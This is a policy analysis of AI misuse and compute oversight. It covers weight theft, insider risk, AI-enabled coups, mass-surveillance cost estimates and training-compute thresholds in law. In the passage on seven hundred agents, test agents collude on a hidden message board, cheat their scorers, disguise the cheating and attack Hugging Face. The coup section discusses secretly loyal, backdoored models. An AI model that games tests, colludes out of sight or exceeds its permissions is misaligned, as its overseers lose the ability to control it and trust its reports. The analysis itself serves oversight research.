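Theft lets a small group run a model that only a huge company could create. The first section's estimate for a frontier training run was $1.5 billion. If the stolen model is the size of K3, the thief could run it on three rented servers for about $1,150 a day, and would take more than 3,500 years to spend as much as the developer did. After the theft, the developer can't see what the thief asks the model, and can't fix or withdraw the copy. The same is true of an open-weight model, but everybody knows when a company publishes weights, while a theft may stay secret for years.

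Most criminals have little reason to steal model weights. The best open-weight models trail the frontier by roughly six to ten months, so stealing a released model gains them less than a year over waiting for a comparable free one. A rival developer or a government may value those months highly, and the lead could last longer for a model like Model 2 if its abilities are well ahead of anything on sale. A rival could also get part of the capability by distillation, without stealing the weights. A government that steals weights still needs chips to run many copies, so export controls on chips would still limit how much it could do with them.

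It is hard for outsiders to judge how well companies protect their weights. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the stronger protections Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's security standard at the time covered ordinary insiders but excluded sophisticated ones and those working for a state. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* says that models able to replace the scarce experts behind new biological weapons would probably need security close to SL4. That is a recommendation to the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following such recommendations alone.

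In *Security*, an undated talk published by the non-profit FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most leading companies were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and that the most advanced might have started on SL4. This is one person's estimate, because companies don't publish their levels. If it is about right, these companies could stop amateurs but not a determined state, and might not stop one of their own engineers.

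Reported breaches give some support to the pessimists. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a syndicated Reuters report, describes how three researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to help them break into OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts in July 2026. From there they reached the repository that holds most of OpenAI's code, though OpenAI says it does not contain the model weights. In 2023, an outsider stole details of GPT-4 from OpenAI's internal messages, and in October 2026 a start-up said it had got into Anthropic's internal messages. No one reported that weights were stolen in any of these cases.

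In January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing thousands of pages about the company's AI technology on behalf of China, in the best-documented theft by an AI company's employee. ABC News' *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* reported in 2024, when prosecutors first charged him, that he had access to confidential information about Google's supercomputing data centres. Prosecutors alleged that he had begun uploading files to a personal account two years earlier, and that a Chinese company offered him a job as chief technology officer within weeks. Documents like these can help a rival build a better cluster, but the rival still has to pay for the chips and the training run, both of which it can skip if it has stolen weights.

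### Leaders who turn an organisation's AI to their own ends

Controls on employees depend on the people in charge wanting them to work. In a 2025 report, summarised in Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power, including in an established democracy. They think the likeliest plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies.

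Their argument starts from the fact that even dictators depend on other people. Soldiers have to fight and civil servants have to carry out instructions, and a coup fails if enough of them refuse. AI could remove this check once it surpasses the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber attack. A leader could then replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him, and those systems would not refuse an order on moral grounds unless somebody had trained them to.

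The plotters could use AI systems that appear to serve everyone but are secretly loyal to one person. Such a system might work for an army or a ministry for years and pass its tests, then favour that person at the decisive moment. In 2025 Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute found that planting hidden behaviour in a model does not necessarily get harder as models get larger. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* argues that AI systems in government agencies can pose the same risk as human insiders, but that programmes for detecting insiders have not yet adapted to them.

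Exclusive access would give a few people the best planning and cyber weapons. It would also make the other two steps easier. A chief executive who alone controls a model that can do AI research could have it train the next model to have a hidden loyalty, and fewer employees would have to know.

Extra compute helps the plotters more than it helps a thief, because doing the work of thousands of officials means running thousands of agents at once, though the plotters don't need to buy a data centre because they already run one.

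One objection is that no such AI exists. The Astra models' success on AISI's hardened network is evidence of expert ability in cyber attack, at least in a simulation, but planning a coup takes far more than skill at breaking into a network. Software also can't physically occupy a parliament building, so without large numbers of robots or autonomous weapons, the plotters would still need some soldiers, who could refuse. Davidson and his colleagues could reply that AI only has to reduce the number of willing people the plotters need, and that past coups have succeeded while most of the army stayed in barracks.

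Competition is a more serious problem for the argument about exclusive access. Several companies now have models of similar ability, and open-weight models follow within months, so a would-be dictator's opponents would have good AI too. This protects people only if any lead stays short and they know about it. A few months might be enough to seize power with a much stronger model that nobody else has heard of. Competition also doesn't protect against a hidden loyalty in a system the government has already installed.

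A well-trained model might also refuse to take part, as a soldier might. Refusal would be a real safeguard against an ordinary user, or a general who buys the model from a company, but a weak one against the company's own leaders, who decide how to train the model and can order a version that doesn't refuse.

Other critics worry more about AI taking power for itself, and think that focusing on human plotters misses the larger danger. The two dangers overlap a good deal, because a leader who replaces soldiers and officials with AI has to trust it to keep obeying, and will have removed the people who could step in if it didn't.

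The argument is more convincing about where the danger is heading than about when it will arrive. The danger can begin without a new invention, as long as institutions keep handing over to AI the work that people could once refuse to do.

### Outsiders who use AI to get hired

North Korea has used remote jobs to earn foreign money since before chatbots existed. Its operatives pose as programmers from other countries, work for Western companies and send their pay home, in breach of international sanctions. Anthropic (2025) described in August how some of them had used Claude to invent professional histories, pass coding tests and then do the work once large American technology companies had hired them.

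The operation used to depend on years of specialised training, which limited how many workers North Korea could place. According to Anthropic, people who could not write basic code or professional English without help now held these jobs. In its misuse report of September 2026, Anthropic judges how much AI helps an attacker by speed, scale and depth. Of these, the main gain was probably in scale.

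An impostor needs very little hardware. If an impostor uses the 30-billion-parameter example model to process a million tokens every working day, an H100 can do each day's arithmetic in two and a half minutes. Even if inefficiency made the work take ten times as long, one chip could support about 19 impostors through an eight-hour day.

Anthropic could see this group's activity because the group used a closed model, and the company shut down the accounts. Models that fit on a gaming card usually lag frontier models by 6 to 12 months, so by now they should have roughly the general ability of the Claude models the group was using. They may still be worse at long programming jobs, but if operatives switched to them, no AI developer could see what they were doing.

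The employer would then be the company best placed to notice. It can check that the person in meetings is the one it interviewed, and that the laptop it sent is where the worker claims to be. Neither check depends on the model. The FBI's figure of $13 million for AI-related fraud involving fake applicants and job offers in 2025 probably includes little of this, because an employer who is satisfied with the work has no reason to complain.

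An impostor who is hired gets a salary and the same access as any other employee, including the AI tools the employer pays for. The access may be worth more to the impostor than the salary. At an AI company, those tools could include unreleased models, and the impostor would be in the same position as the employees described above.

### Who gave the orders

Someone monitoring a data centre from outside can see that a large cluster is busy, but not whether it is serving customers or carrying out a chief executive's private project. An inspector who knew every planned training run might notice an extra one of frontier size. Altering an existing model is much harder to spot because it can take so little compute. Fine-tuning a model with 100 billion active parameters on 100 million tokens takes about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or less than two days on a single H100. Even a perfect record of what the chips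 did would not show whether the person who ordered the work had the authority to do so.

A company's own logs can at least connect a request to a person. Anthropic's scaling policy describes a plan called "eyes on everything", under which the company would collect logs of all critical AI development in one place and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems. The company treats the goals in its safety roadmap as public targets, not hard commitments. An appendix to its February 2026 risk report already lists automatic monitoring of proposed code changes and of how employees use Claude Code, its programming tool.

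A recent case at OpenAI shows how logs can help and where they fall short. On 30 September 2026, staff found a small recorder plugged into the back of a television in a conference room that executives used. Prosecutors accuse an OpenAI engineer of planting it. CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices* reports that the criminal complaint cites questions he asked a workplace tool about where leaders held meetings. It also cites prompts, sent from a chatbot account linked to his wife, about building a recorder.

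These are allegations, and his lawyer disputes them. Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man* (2026) quotes the lawyer as calling them "wholly out of character" and pointing out that the charge concerns illegal recording, not work for a foreign government. OpenAI says it has no indication that the engineer improperly accessed or took weights, code or customer data. The company used AI to identify a suspect only after somebody had found the device. If the complaint is right, some of the evidence was in an account that the company did not control.

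Logs are little use against a leader who can delete them or tell the security team to ignore them. Dividing authority is meant to limit what such a leader can do alone. Anthropic's policy recommends controls that bind everyone "up to and including the company's CEO", through separation of access, monitoring or both. Suppose, for illustration, that one employee in a hundred would approve an improper request. If the request needs two independent approvals, the chance of getting both is one in ten thousand. The protection is much weaker against a chief executive who can choose or fire the approvers, so at least one approver should answer to someone else.

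Dividing access slows work, and companies in a race are reluctant to slow down. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that anyone at the company with access to its code could see the technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI says it keeps much of its most sensitive work separate, under strict controls. Will DePue, a researcher who left the company in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

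Outside evaluators don't depend on the chief executive for their jobs, but they do depend on the company for information. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's account of the risks of automated AI research in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). METR had no complaint about how Anthropic presented the available evidence, but wanted its surveys of how staff use AI internally to cover more people and offer finer-grained answers. A review like this can catch weak reasoning or thin evidence, but is much less likely to catch a leader who hides a project from the staff who prepare the company's report.

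Legislators have the same problem. After Claude models broke into outside systems, Greg Casar, a US congressman, asked Anthropic for details. A follow-up letter from the Office of Rep. Casar lists questions that he says the company had not fully answered, such as whether anyone had warned it beforehand and which internal systems a compromised model could reach. The answers to these two questions might be found in the company's records or come from an employee, but they could not be found in satellite images or a chip register.

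DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, a reprinted New York Times report, describes how two people at OpenAI told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to go as fast as possible. The attack on Hugging Face came months later. OpenAI says it has internal channels for reporting safety concerns, but these achieve little when the people who receive the reports have already made up their minds.

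Whistleblower protection lets employees take a warning to a regulator without losing their jobs or facing a lawsuit. Without it, they may still talk to reporters. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen sources who say the gap between AI's power and human control is widening dangerously fast. A regulator can do more with such a warning than a reporter can, because it can demand the logs and check the claim.

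Employees can report only what they see, and automation may leave them seeing less. Anthropic recommends its strictest controls on insiders for when AI can replace all of a company's researchers or has dramatically accelerated AI progress. By then a leader might need very few people to carry out an improper order, so few would be able to report it.

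## Mass surveillance and large fleets of agents

A fraudster who already has enough text for every target gains little from extra compute, which is why ten old chips covered all the campaigns that Puri costed. Somebody who wants to watch a whole population gains much more, because each additional person adds messages to read, some messages deserve a closer look, and new ones arrive every day. The harm from surveillance therefore keeps growing with inference compute long after a scam or propaganda campaign would have stopped gaining from it.

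### Reading fifty million people's messages

Suppose a government wants to use a model with 32 billion active parameters to read everything that 50 million people write or say on the phone. Each person produces 10,000 tokens per day, which is about 7,500 words, or 50 minutes of transcribed speech. These round figures are illustrative and don't describe any known system.

- Tokens per day: (5 × 10⁷) × 10⁴ = 5 × 10¹¹
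- Arithmetic per day: 2 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (5 × 10¹¹) = 3.2 × 10²² FLOP
- What one H100 can do in a day, at 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second: about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP
- H100s needed: about 930

The chips would cost about $32 million to buy and would draw about a megawatt. Renting them at the $2 per chip per hour assumed earlier would cost $16 million a year, or about 33 cents for each person watched. A model with a tenth as many active parameters would need only 93 chips, which would fit in twelve servers and rent for $1.6 million a year.

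The assumed speed is more realistic here than for a chatbot, because a model can read many tokens at once but has to write them one at a time. That speed would be too optimistic if the model wrote a long report on everybody. The estimate doesn't include transcribing the calls.

By the same arithmetic, one H100 running the larger model could process messages as fast as about 54,000 people produce them, so a town council or a large employer could use a single chip to read all the messages it has access to.

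The smaller model would judge messages less well, but the government could have it read everything and pass the most suspicious 1% to a better model. A second model the size of Kimi K3 would need about 30 more H100s, for a total of around 120.

Dealing with the system's mistakes is harder than getting the hardware. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the government is looking for 5,000 people among the 50 million, and that the system finds all of them but wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would flag about 500,000 people by mistake, and they would make up about 99% of the list. Checking the list takes either a large staff or a lot more compute, though a government that mainly wants to frighten people might not bother.

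### From reading to investigating

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson et al., 2026) tested an AI agent with web search on 338 users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers removed the identifying details and asked the agent to work out who each person was. It correctly identified 67% of them, and about 90% of the names it gave were right. Each search cost between $1 and $4 and took minutes, while a human investigator might have needed hours.

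The agent would find a smaller share of people who had tried to hide their identity, because people who link to their own LinkedIn page have not tried very hard. It identified between 25% and 52% of the people in two smaller sets of Reddit users. It also named 9 of 33 scientists from interview transcripts that Anthropic had published with some details removed, though the researchers could check those matches only by hand.

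More computing for each person also reduces mistakes. In a separate experiment, Lermen and colleagues matched forum accounts to LinkedIn profiles and required 99% of the matches to be right. A system that only searched for similar profiles found 4.4% of the true matches at that standard. Having a model then reason about the best candidates raised this to 45.1%.

Investigating all 50 million people once at these prices would cost $50 million to $200 million. Doing it every month would cost $600 million to $2.4 billion a year, enough for the government to rent between 34,000 and 137,000 H100s year-round. These numbers of H100s are probably too high, because the prices the researchers paid include the AI company's profit. Even so, investigating everybody takes a large data centre, far more than the cluster needed to read everybody's messages, which a medium-sized company could own.

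That difference may not last. The price of a fixed level of benchmark performance has fallen five- to tenfold a year. If that continued, the spending needed for the monthly investigation would fall within two years to the equivalent of a few hundred to a few thousand chips.

### What governments have done so far

The closest known system to the imaginary one above is in Mali. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that one subscriber, probably a consultant working with the state intelligence service, had used Claude to build a platform called Lakana 360. The platform collects call records, text messages and phone calls from all three national mobile operators, which together have about 25 million SIM cards. It can recognise a person's voice on a different SIM card, flag people who use encryption and infer secret meetings. The subscriber had Claude remove the step that asked for a court order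 before the platform wrote a dossier on a phone number.

By this account, the platform collects data on almost everybody, but its language model writes dossiers only on the numbers officials choose. That takes very little compute. If officials asked for 10,000 dossiers a day and each one drew on 50,000 tokens of records, the 32-billion-parameter model would need a single H100 for most of the day. Matching voices would take more compute. A country can therefore use AI to surveil its whole population long before it has the compute for AI to read everything.

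The other cases Anthropic describes involve less data still.

| Operation | What Claude did | Reported volume |
|---|---|---|
| Two linked units in Iran | Wrote surveillance software and analysed posts | 155,216 tweets, from which a unit picked 39 opposition accounts |
| A religious affairs intelligence office in China | Compiled dossiers on clergy and Chinese people abroad | Thousands of investigations a month |
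| A probable contractor for the Chinese government | Scored news by political sensitivity and wrote briefings | 15 to 30 or more articles a day |
| A commercial surveillance company | Sorted social media users by place, group and politics | Batches of about 25 posts |

Reading all 155,216 tweets, at 100 tokens each, would take the 32-billion-parameter model about 41 minutes on one H100. The harm came from what officials could do with the results. In one Chinese case, Claude refused to write a weekly report on unrest, but later produced guidance that named ten private citizens for what the authorities call "control". Control can mean coercive questioning or close monitoring of where a person goes and whom they talk to.

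Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's work on such threats, says AI has made state surveillance cheaper but has not fundamentally changed whom governments target, according to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026). The Chinese religious affairs office used to employ many teams of analysts and now has a single office. That supports Klein's view for now, though a government that can afford to watch a thousand times as many people may soon expand whom it targets.

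Earlier reports from OpenAI describe more tentative use. The Star's *OpenAI bans accounts appearing to work on a surveillance tool* (2025) covers users who had ChatGPT write sales pitches and fix code for a tool that probably came from China. In OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025), one user asked for a proposal for a system to compare transport bookings with police records and predict the movements of Uyghurs. These users mostly asked for designs and advertising, and did not use ChatGPT for the monitoring itself. The two companies observed different customers, and OpenAI calls its evidence a limited snapshot, so these reports are weak evidence of a progression from sales pitches in 2025 to daily reports in 2026.

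Both companies can see only the people who use their services. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that the same group may use different AI models at different stages of its work. Klein has seen some groups move to open-weight models when Anthropic's safeguards became too much trouble. In Mali the finished platform already ran on local models, so banning the consultant ended the design help but did not stop the platform.

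Governments with their own AI industry don't need Claude. In *The party's AI*, a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank partly funded by the Australian government, Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) used procurement documents, company filings and job adverts to study China. They found that AI now does much of the country's online censorship but still relies on people for political and cultural judgement, as more than 100 adverts for human censors showed.

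Ryan and colleagues also found that the Chinese government is paying for language models in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean to monitor what people say in those languages. Commercial models such as DeepSeek's are not good enough at this, because companies earn little from serving such small groups. The state therefore has to pay for at least some of the training itself, whereas in most kinds of misuse somebody else has already paid to train the model.

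### Seven hundred agents in one attack

A surveillance agency that ran thousands of AI investigators would also want them to work together. The best evidence that agents can do this comes from an accident in July 2026, when many of the agents OpenAI was testing on hacking exercises attacked Hugging Face without being told to. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what researchers from METR and Redwood Research, both AI safety non-profits, learned from about 1,300 records of the agents' work.

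About 1,200 agents were working in test environments meant to keep them apart. On 8 July, one of them decided that it could not solve its exercise honestly and set up a message board. Within a few hours, more than 50 others were posting on it. Together they found a way to cheat on all the exercises, then spent days trying to make the cheating look legitimate. Some agents deliberately ended their own runs to gather information for the others.

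This led to the attack on Hugging Face. One agent found login details for the site and later a way to get data out of its servers. Within hours, hundreds of agents were using the method, and about 700 eventually joined in. Their most common stated reason was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

A human organisation would find it hard to teach hundreds of staff a new technique in an afternoon. If agents can share a way of tracking people that quickly, a surveillance agency could improve its methods across the whole operation as soon as one agent found something that worked. But the agents in this case broke their operator's rules to pursue a goal it had not set. That worried OpenAI, and it would worry an intelligence service just as much.

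Greenblatt does not say how many chips or tokens the agents used, so the hardware used to run a fleet of this size is unknown. Most of the activity came from an internal OpenAI model, and about 5% came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

### When the watcher owns the data centre

In mass surveillance, the government that enforces the rules on compute may also be the one misusing it. It can buy the chips openly, put them in its own building and exempt itself from reporting what they do. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* cites Britain as an example of a country that exempts its intelligence agencies from many of its rules on AI. The agencies use AI on large amounts of public and private data, almost entirely in secret.

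Surveillance used to need many willing people. Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), a personal post by an OpenAI employee, notes that about 1% of East Germans were informants for the secret police, in addition to its full-time staff. AI agents would not leak information or refuse illegal orders. This is also a central worry about leaders who use AI to seize power. The post gives the hypothetical example of an AI-staffed tax agency told to audit the government's opponents. Each audit might look proper to the agent doing it, because the agent would not know why somebody had picked that person.

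A company that supplies a model can refuse to let it be used for mass surveillance. In February 2026 the US Department of War demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Zeale reports that a senior official argued the department would never conduct mass domestic surveillance because it was already illegal. Hours later, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. He pointed out that some surveillance of this kind is still legal, because the government can buy detailed records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant. AI can combine these records into a picture of anyone's life.

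President Trump then ordered the federal government to stop working with Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI signed a contract with the department that rules out domestic mass surveillance, including the analysis of data bought from companies. Windows on Theory welcomes those terms but notes that they do not apply to domestic agencies such as the FBI. The post adds that imperfect safeguards can still prevent mass surveillance, because an operation on that scale gives them many chances to detect it. This argument works well for a closed model whose developer can see the requests. It is weaker for classified work, where abuse is harder to detect, and it fails once an agency runs an open-weight model on its own servers.

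Large companies are in a similar position when they own the chips and already hold their users' messages. Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance sell AI censorship tools to smaller Chinese firms, which must by law censor their users. A government can restrain a company, but this offers little protection when the government is the company's customer.

Other countries' ability to apply pressure is also limited. Under November's US export rule, a Chinese company that rented 930 H100s in another country would exceed the limit of about 750, but one that used the smaller model and rented 93 would be far below it.

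Access to the data may be easier to restrict than access to the chips. A model can't read messages that the government can't decrypt, and 930 H100s are no use for surveillance without data to process. Courts can require warrants, and legislatures can stop agencies from buying personal records. In *AI-Powered Surveillance Is Turning the United States into a Digital Police State*, Epstein (2026) argues for state privacy laws that would keep such records from federal agencies. Epstein works for the American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts, which is campaigning for one of these laws. Such laws would help most where courts can still overrule the government. In Mali, the law already required a court order for some of these records, and the consultant designed the platform to get round that requirement.

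## What oversight of chips, data centres and cloud services can reach

Warrants and privacy laws restrict access to data. Laws written for advanced AI mostly place duties on developers, based on the compute used to develop a model or the size of the company. Other proposals would place duties on cloud providers or owners of large clusters. These laws and proposals can reach a misuser only at a stage that requires visible hardware or someone else's service.

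| Case | Compute to create the model | Compute to run it | What scale adds | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scams and fake media | About 10²⁴ FLOP, already spent by a developer | One gaming card | More messages, and more calls at once | Victims, payment companies, the developer of a closed model |
| Political persuasion | The same | A dozen gaming cards or one server for a million conversations | More conversations, if people will talk | Sellers of adverts, social networks, recipients |
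| Biological misuse | 10²¹ to 10²⁴ FLOP for design tools, far more for leading chatbots | An account, a gaming card or one H100 | Little, because laboratory work is the bottleneck | The developer of a closed model, DNA suppliers |
| Cyber attacks | About 10²⁵ FLOP or more for the best models | One to several rented servers | More attempts and longer attacks | The target, the developer of a closed model, the cloud provider |
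| Foreign open-weight models | Perhaps 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Kimi K3 | About three servers for K3 | More users and more copies | The host; before release, the developer's government |
| Scattered training | 5 × 10²³ FLOP in the largest public run | One H100 for that model | A stronger model, with growing waste | Anyone who reads the call for volunteers; the power company at a large site |
| Insiders | A frontier training run, which the employer pays for | A tiny share of the employer's data centre | Little for a thief, a great deal for a leader replacing officials | Colleagues and whoever reads the company's logs |
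| Mass surveillance | Usually an existing model | About 100 to 1,000 H100s to read 50 million people's messages, tens of thousands to investigate everyone monthly | More people watched, more closely | The developer of a closed model, courts, the agency's own staff |

The person who misuses a model is nearly always someone other than the one who paid to train it. Rules about large hardware therefore mainly affect developers before they release a model, and rarely the person who misuses it.

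### Training thresholds in Europe, California and New York

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer has to notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine developers began a year later. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as carrying systemic risk, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model shouldn't be classified that way.

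California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including later fine-tuning. Their developers must publish information about each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely follows the Californian law but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

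Under these laws, the developer adds up its own FLOP, and outsiders can check the total only roughly, from the model's size and the amount of training text. None of the laws requires computation to be measured on the chips themselves.

| Model | Estimated training FLOP | Above the EU's line? | Above the line in California and New York? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4, original version | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
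| Kimi K3 | 1.9 × 10²⁵, if Moonshot used 30 trillion tokens | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| Evo 2, for DNA | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| Covenant-72B, trained by volunteers | 4.8 × 10²³ | No | No |

K3 would reach the European threshold if it was trained on 16 trillion tokens, but it would reach the Californian one only at 160 trillion, far more than developers normally use. The conclusion for California therefore hardly depends on the guess about how much text K3 was trained on. By this calculation, the American state laws do not cover a model that British and American evaluators judged able to attack small company networks on its own.

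The European threshold probably covers K3 if Moonshot offers the model in the EU, wherever the company is based. But a fine would come after the weights had spread. The AI Act also exempts military and national-security uses, so it does little to constrain an intelligence agency that runs a model on its own cluster.

### Is training compute a good guide to danger?

Sara Hooker, who led the AI company Cohere's research lab, argued in 2024 that the reasoning from compute to risk is weak. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), which summarises her essay for policymakers, describes two weak links in that reasoning. The first is between compute and capability. A developer can improve a model without much extra compute by cleaning its training data, tuning the finished model or finding a better design.

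The second weak link is between capability and risk. Two equally capable models can differ in their training data, where people use them and how well they refuse harmful requests. *Guardrails Under Test*, from the Combating Terrorism Center at the US military academy at West Point, treats capability as the upper limit of the threat. Below that limit, the threat depends critically on what the model agrees to do and for whom, which a FLOP count does not measure.

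One of Cohere's examples is Falcon 180B, which did worse than Meta's Llama-3 8B despite having more than twenty times as many parameters. Comparing parameters instead of training compute exaggerates the gap. Falcon was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens and Llama on about 15 trillion, so Falcon took 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and Llama took 7.2 × 10²³. Llama, released seven months later, did better with about a fifth of the compute, which is still a large error if compute is used to measure danger.

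Another of the criticisms now looks wrong. Cohere wrote in July 2024 that no existing model was likely to meet the thresholds, which would leave immediate risks uncovered. If Epoch AI's estimates are right, training the original GPT-4 had already used twice as much computation as the European limit, and training Grok 4 has since used five times the Californian one. Cohere has a commercial interest in the question, since it sells models and would have to comply with such rules, but that doesn't affect whether the argument about data and tuning is sound.

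Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended thresholds the same year, but only as a first filter. They would use the FLOP count to choose which models to examine, then base the developer's obligations on what the examination finds. A developer can estimate the count before training starts, and measuring it costs almost nothing. Cohere accepts much of this, including that compute is quantifiable, that outsiders can verify it and that the figure is often known early.

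The reply works well against false alarms, because the developer of a harmless model above the threshold only has to do some testing and paperwork. It works less well for dangerous models below the threshold, since nobody examines them. To help catch these, the Commission can designate smaller models, and the 2023 American order set a separate threshold for biological data. Both remedies require somebody to suspect the model, or the type of model, in advance.

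Hooker's criticism is therefore a good reason not to use a threshold as a certificate of safety, and a weaker reason to abolish it.

### Regulating companies instead of models

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed a different trigger in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. They would place duties on large frontier AI developers, regardless of the model. A company's total spending on AI research could determine whether it is covered. They argue that much of the danger comes from what a company does as a whole, including how it guards its models' weights and uses the models internally.

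The insider cases support them, because a duty that starts only when a model is released would never apply to an internal model such as Anthropic's Model 2.

California's law already combines a compute threshold with a revenue threshold. Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and whose corporate group has annual revenue above $500 million, have the extra duties of publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks and sending the state summaries of their risk assessments for internal use of their models. Illinois's SB 315 also ties duties to a developer's size.

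A revenue test would miss some developers. Safe Superintelligence, an American start-up founded in 2024, raised billions of dollars before it had anything to sell. A spending test would cover such a company, but neither test would cover the university group behind a biological design tool or the volunteers who train a model on scattered hardware. Rules that apply to companies also rely heavily on what each company chooses to tell the regulator, which makes whistleblower protection very important.

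### How much warning the largest developers can give

The companies that these laws cover are not the ones running romance scams. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give a reason to oversee them anyway. Their model of AI development has two steps. An investment of *i* dollars buys an amount of calculation *b*, and algorithms turn that calculation into performance *p*:

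- b = f_h(i), where f_h depends on the price and speed of hardware
- p = f_a(b), where f_a depends on the quality of the algorithms

An AI model's performance depends on how much computing power the developer's money buys and how efficiently the algorithms use it, and both improve every year. This has an access effect, because a given level of performance costs less and more people can afford it. It also has a performance effect, because every budget, including the largest, buys better performance than before.

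Image recognition shows how quickly training costs can fall. The amount of calculation hardware provided per dollar roughly doubled every two years, and better algorithms halved the calculation needed every nine months. Together, these trends would cut costs about 3.6-fold a year (2^(1/2) × 2^(12/9)), or 160-fold over four years. The actual cost of training one standard classifier fell at least 200-fold, from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

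When the largest investor is the first to develop a model with a dangerous ability, a smaller company can afford the same ability later, but by then the largest investor has reached a more dangerous one. New dangers therefore keep appearing first at the largest companies, and a government that monitors these companies learns which dangers will later spread. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, call the interval before others catch up the "critical period". They want governments to use it to assess what would happen if the ability became common, and companies to use it to build defences.

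Judging by the lags seen in 2026, that period is shorter than falling costs would suggest. If the compute needed falls sixfold a year and hardware gains add another 1.4-fold, costs fall 8.5-fold a year. At that rate, a developer with 1% of the leader's budget needs about two years and two months to match what the leader can do today. But the best open-weight models trail by only six to ten months in general and, by AISI's measure, by four to seven months in cyber skills.

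The difference arises because the companies just behind the frontier are well funded. Moonshot may have used as much compute on K3 as OpenAI used on GPT-4, and some developers may save more through distillation. When such a company publishes its weights, everyone else can use the model without waiting for training to become cheaper. Pilz and colleagues recognise that capabilities can spread this way and call the spread irreversible. But their basic model covers people who train their own models, while misusers in 2026 mostly download one. The length of the warning now depends more on when a few well-funded companies publish their weights than on the price of chips.

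A software company can fix many flaws in its own products in six months, but that is a short time for developing a vaccine. Heim and Pilz warn that biotechnology may greatly favour the attacker even when defenders have better models. They suggest that governments prepare ways to delay the spread of AI abilities that favour attackers in this way, including tighter control of access to compute.

The warning period may also start before any government hears about the danger. If a company uses a model internally for three months before telling anyone outside, half of a six-month warning period has already passed.

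For some kinds of misuse, overseeing the largest developers no longer gives early warning. Pilz and colleagues note that leaders lose their advantage on tasks where performance has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better program would add little. Scam emails are probably near such a ceiling, because a better model adds little to an email that the victim already believes. Cyber attacks show no sign of a ceiling yet, given how far the newest Astra models got on a network that defeated GPT-5.6 Sol. Overseeing the largest developers is most useful where the best model can still do something that the second best can't.

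Some dangers may not appear first at the largest developers. Heim and Pilz mention specialised models of how viruses interact with the cells they infect, which could aid weapons development without needing much compute to train.

### How thresholds lose force

The access effect also wears down any fixed threshold. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls between 3-fold and 60-fold a year, a range that includes Epoch AI's sixfold. A capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would then need the following amounts in two years:

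- At 3-fold a year: 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just above the EU's line
- At 6-fold a year: 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below every general threshold now in law
- At 60-fold a year: 2.8 × 10²² FLOP, or 19 hours' work for a thousand H100s

The largest developers are also increasing the compute they use, recently about fivefold a year. A fixed threshold will therefore cover more and more new frontier models, some of them harmless, while the capabilities that first justified it become achievable with less compute than the threshold. Lowering the threshold every year would keep those capabilities covered, but it would also bring in more harmless models. Cohere recommends thresholds that move with the technology, but a regulator would still have to choose whether to raise or lower them.

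Barnett describes a system much stricter than any current law. Governments would ban training above a set limit, gather all clusters above a certain size into monitored data centres, track the production of new chips, and restrict research that makes training cheaper. He accepts that comprehensive monitoring may not suit regulatory systems that rely on legal liability or company reports.

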